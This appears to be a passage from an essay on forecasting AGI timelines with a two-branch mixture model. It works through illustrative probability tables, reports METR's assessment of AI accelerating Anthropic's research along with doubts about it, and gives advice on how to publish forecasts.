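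This example sets p at 70%, the middle of the range supported by the history of AI disputes. The scaling timeline has a constant rate of 13% a year with no delay, and the missing-ingredient timeline has a rate of 4% a year after a three-year delay. These inputs are all invented, and other forecasters should replace them with their own.

| AGI by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 |
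|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the present approach suffices | 23% | 41% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| If an ingredient is missing | 0% | 4% | 21% | 36% | 57% | 71% | 94% |
| Combined | 16% | 30% | 55% | 69% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

The combined median is late 2034, and the 10–90% range runs from early 2028 to the end of 2059. Averaging the two timelines' medians, 2032 and 2047, would have given 2036, which is close only because the missing-ingredient median is fairly early. If the discovery rate were 1% a year, averaging would give 2052, while the combined median would be 2035.

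Both timelines eventually reach 100%. Someone who thinks AGI may be impossible, or governments may permanently ban it, needs a third timeline that stays at 0%.

The next table shows what happens when only p changes.

| Probability that the present approach suffices | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2035 | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 36% | 2040 | 2078 |
| 50% | 22% | 45% | 2037 | 2070 |
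| 70% | 30% | 55% | 2034 | 2059 |
| 90% | 37% | 64% | 2033 | 2048 |

Lowering p from 90% to 30% makes the median eight years later and the 90% date 30 years later, so the skeptics mainly affect the timeline's late tail. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030 doesn't need a precise p, since the probability of AGI by then is at least 15% in every row, but someone designing a pension system does, because that plan depends on the late tail.

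The weights in a mixture should also change as years pass without AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and nothing else has been learned, p should fall from 70% to 59%, because the scaling hypothesis gave AGI a higher probability of arriving by then than its rival did. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, p should be 48%.

### How AI could shorten the search

A missing ingredient delays AGI only until someone finds it, and AI now does part of the research. The best evidence on how much AI helps is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

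Their main published measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues take that to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

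The researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress in AI comes from more training computation and from better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. To double the overall pace, they have to find improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as thought, and AI doesn't conjure up extra chips. If labor and experimental computation matter equally, then

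$$\text{speed of discovery} = \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computation}}$$

and with the same computation, two to three times as many discoveries require four to nine times as much labor. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The useful number for the missing ingredient is its yearly rate of discovery. If finding it is like finding any other improvement, AI would raise a 4% rate to between 8% and 12%. The table keeps the rest of the illustration unchanged and adds a 1% rate for skeptics who think the ingredient is a long way off.

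| Yearly rate of finding the ingredient | AGI by 2035 if it is missing | Median, p = 90% | Median, p = 70% | Median, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2033 | 2035 | 2064 |
| 4% | 21% | 2033 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 8% | 38% | 2032 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 12% | 51% | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |

If the chance of finding a new design is 1% a year, the dispute over scaling shifts the forecast by 31 years. At 12% a year, it shifts the forecast by about two, and the skeptics could be entirely right about today's networks without changing anyone's plans much. This calculation slightly exaggerates how much a faster search reduces the effect of the dispute, because AI that speeds up the search would speed up ordinary scaling too. If both rates double, the gap between p = 90% and p = 30% is five years, compared with just under four if only the search rate doubles.

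### Reasons to doubt the speed-up

The estimate is shaky. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 with all developers' models included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The benchmarks are also close to saturated. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for continuing acceleration relies on models that outsiders can't test.

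It is even harder to check how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the public version. Bot Mutiny adds that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) still thinks the central finding is significant, and notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

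Other figures from the company need the same caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that is a 2.8-fold gain in productivity under the square-root rule, or less if the new code is wordier or less useful. Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, possible but "not inevitable".

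For the skeptics' branch, the most important doubt is whether improving the present approach faster would also speed up the discovery of a different one. METR measured well-specified tasks, but Cindy Wu argues that most of the work in reaching AGI is turning vague goals into targets that a system can pursue without gaming them. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses her comment. If she is right, an AI that is excellent at hitting targets would still leave most of that work to people.

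Patel replies that good general targets exist, such as a model's loss on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Discoveries also spread beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and reasoning models started out on school mathematics and simple programming. This reply is reasonable for improvements that help immediately, but weaker for an idea that performs worse on every current measure for ten years before it succeeds, as neural networks did before 2012.

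Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The gains from data came mainly from filtering and from synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Patel takes this as a good sign for automation, because AI can do such work. But a skeptic can argue from the same evidence that little of the recent progress came from new architectures, the only kind of progress that would help if the architecture is the problem.

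A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the mixture too, without deciding who is right. If there is an even chance that AI doubles the rate of finding a new ingredient or makes no difference, the probability of AGI by 2035 in the missing-ingredient branch rises from 21% to 30%, and the combined forecast rises from 55% to 57%. METR's assessment is a good reason to reduce the skeptics' influence on the date, but removing that influence would require much more confidence in the assessment and in its relevance to new designs.

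### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Two forecasters have put odds on this question since METR's assessment came out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a podcast episode from November 27, Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%, or 10–20% in the conversation itself.

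They disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, and the resulting better AI finds more, through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too limited to justify giving this scenario a high probability.

Erdil isn't obviously an architectural skeptic. He expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any computer game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems learn inefficiently from data, which is close to Chollet's complaint. He expects this and similar limits to "melt away" once AI has taken over AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. In the mixture,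 his view implies such a high rate of finding missing ingredients that p hardly matters.

The illustration gives a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, which is within Erdil's range, although he was asked about a more demanding event. Raising p from 30% to 90% would raise that chance from 7% to 21%, a difference of 14 points, while Erdil and Kokotajlo are at least 30 points apart. In forecasts for the next two years, beliefs about how much AI speeds up its own development can therefore matter more than beliefs about whether an ingredient is missing. If p is 70% and AGI is impossible that soon in the missing-ingredient branch, the scaling branch would need to give AGI a more than 71% chance by the end of 2028 to reach Kokotajlo's 50%.

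Kokotajlo and Erdil don't regard their disagreement as very large, and they are right in one respect, because weighting their forecasts equally gives at least a 30% chance of such AI by the end of 2028, which is enough to justify preparing for it. If 2028 ends without such AI, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the odds between their forecasts should move towards Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6. If such AI arrives by then, the odds should move towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of at least 2.5.

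### What to publish

The combined curve is the least informative part of a mixture forecast, because a reader who sees only "55% by 2035" can't tell whether it reflects two confident hypotheses or one vague one. The published forecast should let readers put in their own p and recalculate. Using the illustration, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, whether or not companies have adopted it |
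| Date of forecast | December 2026 |
| Present approach suffices | 70%, with 50–90% defensible |
| AGI by 2035 if it suffices | 69% |
| AGI by 2035 if an ingredient is missing | 21%, assuming a 4% yearly rate and a three-year delay |
| Combined | 30% by 2030, 55% by 2035, 90% by 2059 |
| Combined, for p from 50% to 90% | 45–64% by 2035 |

The first step is to define the event, because people use "timeline" for events that could be years apart. Mowshowitz lists several, including when an AI gains a certain ability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

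Adamczewski advises against reducing a forecast to its median year, and suggests giving two points on the curve if there is room for only one sentence. The 2023 survey's forecast then becomes "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. A fair sentence for the illustration would be that AGI has about a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2059. This avoids the word "expected", which readers tend to take as a promise.

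The forecast should also list the observations that would change it, and which part each one would change. For example, p would change depending on whether an agent can match a typical new hire after three months on the job without retraining. If the forecaster thinks a "yes" by the end of 2028 has a 60% chance if the present approach suffices and a 30% chance if an ingredient is missing, then, leaving aside the passage of time, a "yes" would raise p from 70% to 82% and the forecast for 2035 from 55% to 61%. A "no" would lower them to 57% and 49%. Readers who learn this in advance won't expect one result to settle the matter.

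The rate of finding missing ingredients should go up if AI-run research produces a new architecture that beats today's networks on the same computation, even if AGI turns out to need a different design. The rate should go back towards 4% if outsiders repeat METR's assessment at several companies and find a speed-up of 1.2. A long shortage of chips or electricity would slow the scaling timeline without changing p.

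Forecasters should keep earlier versions of their forecasts online, with their dates and inputs. When a forecast moves from 2034 to 2031, readers can see whether the forecaster changed their mind about the skeptics, about the speed of AI research, or only about the definition of AGI.
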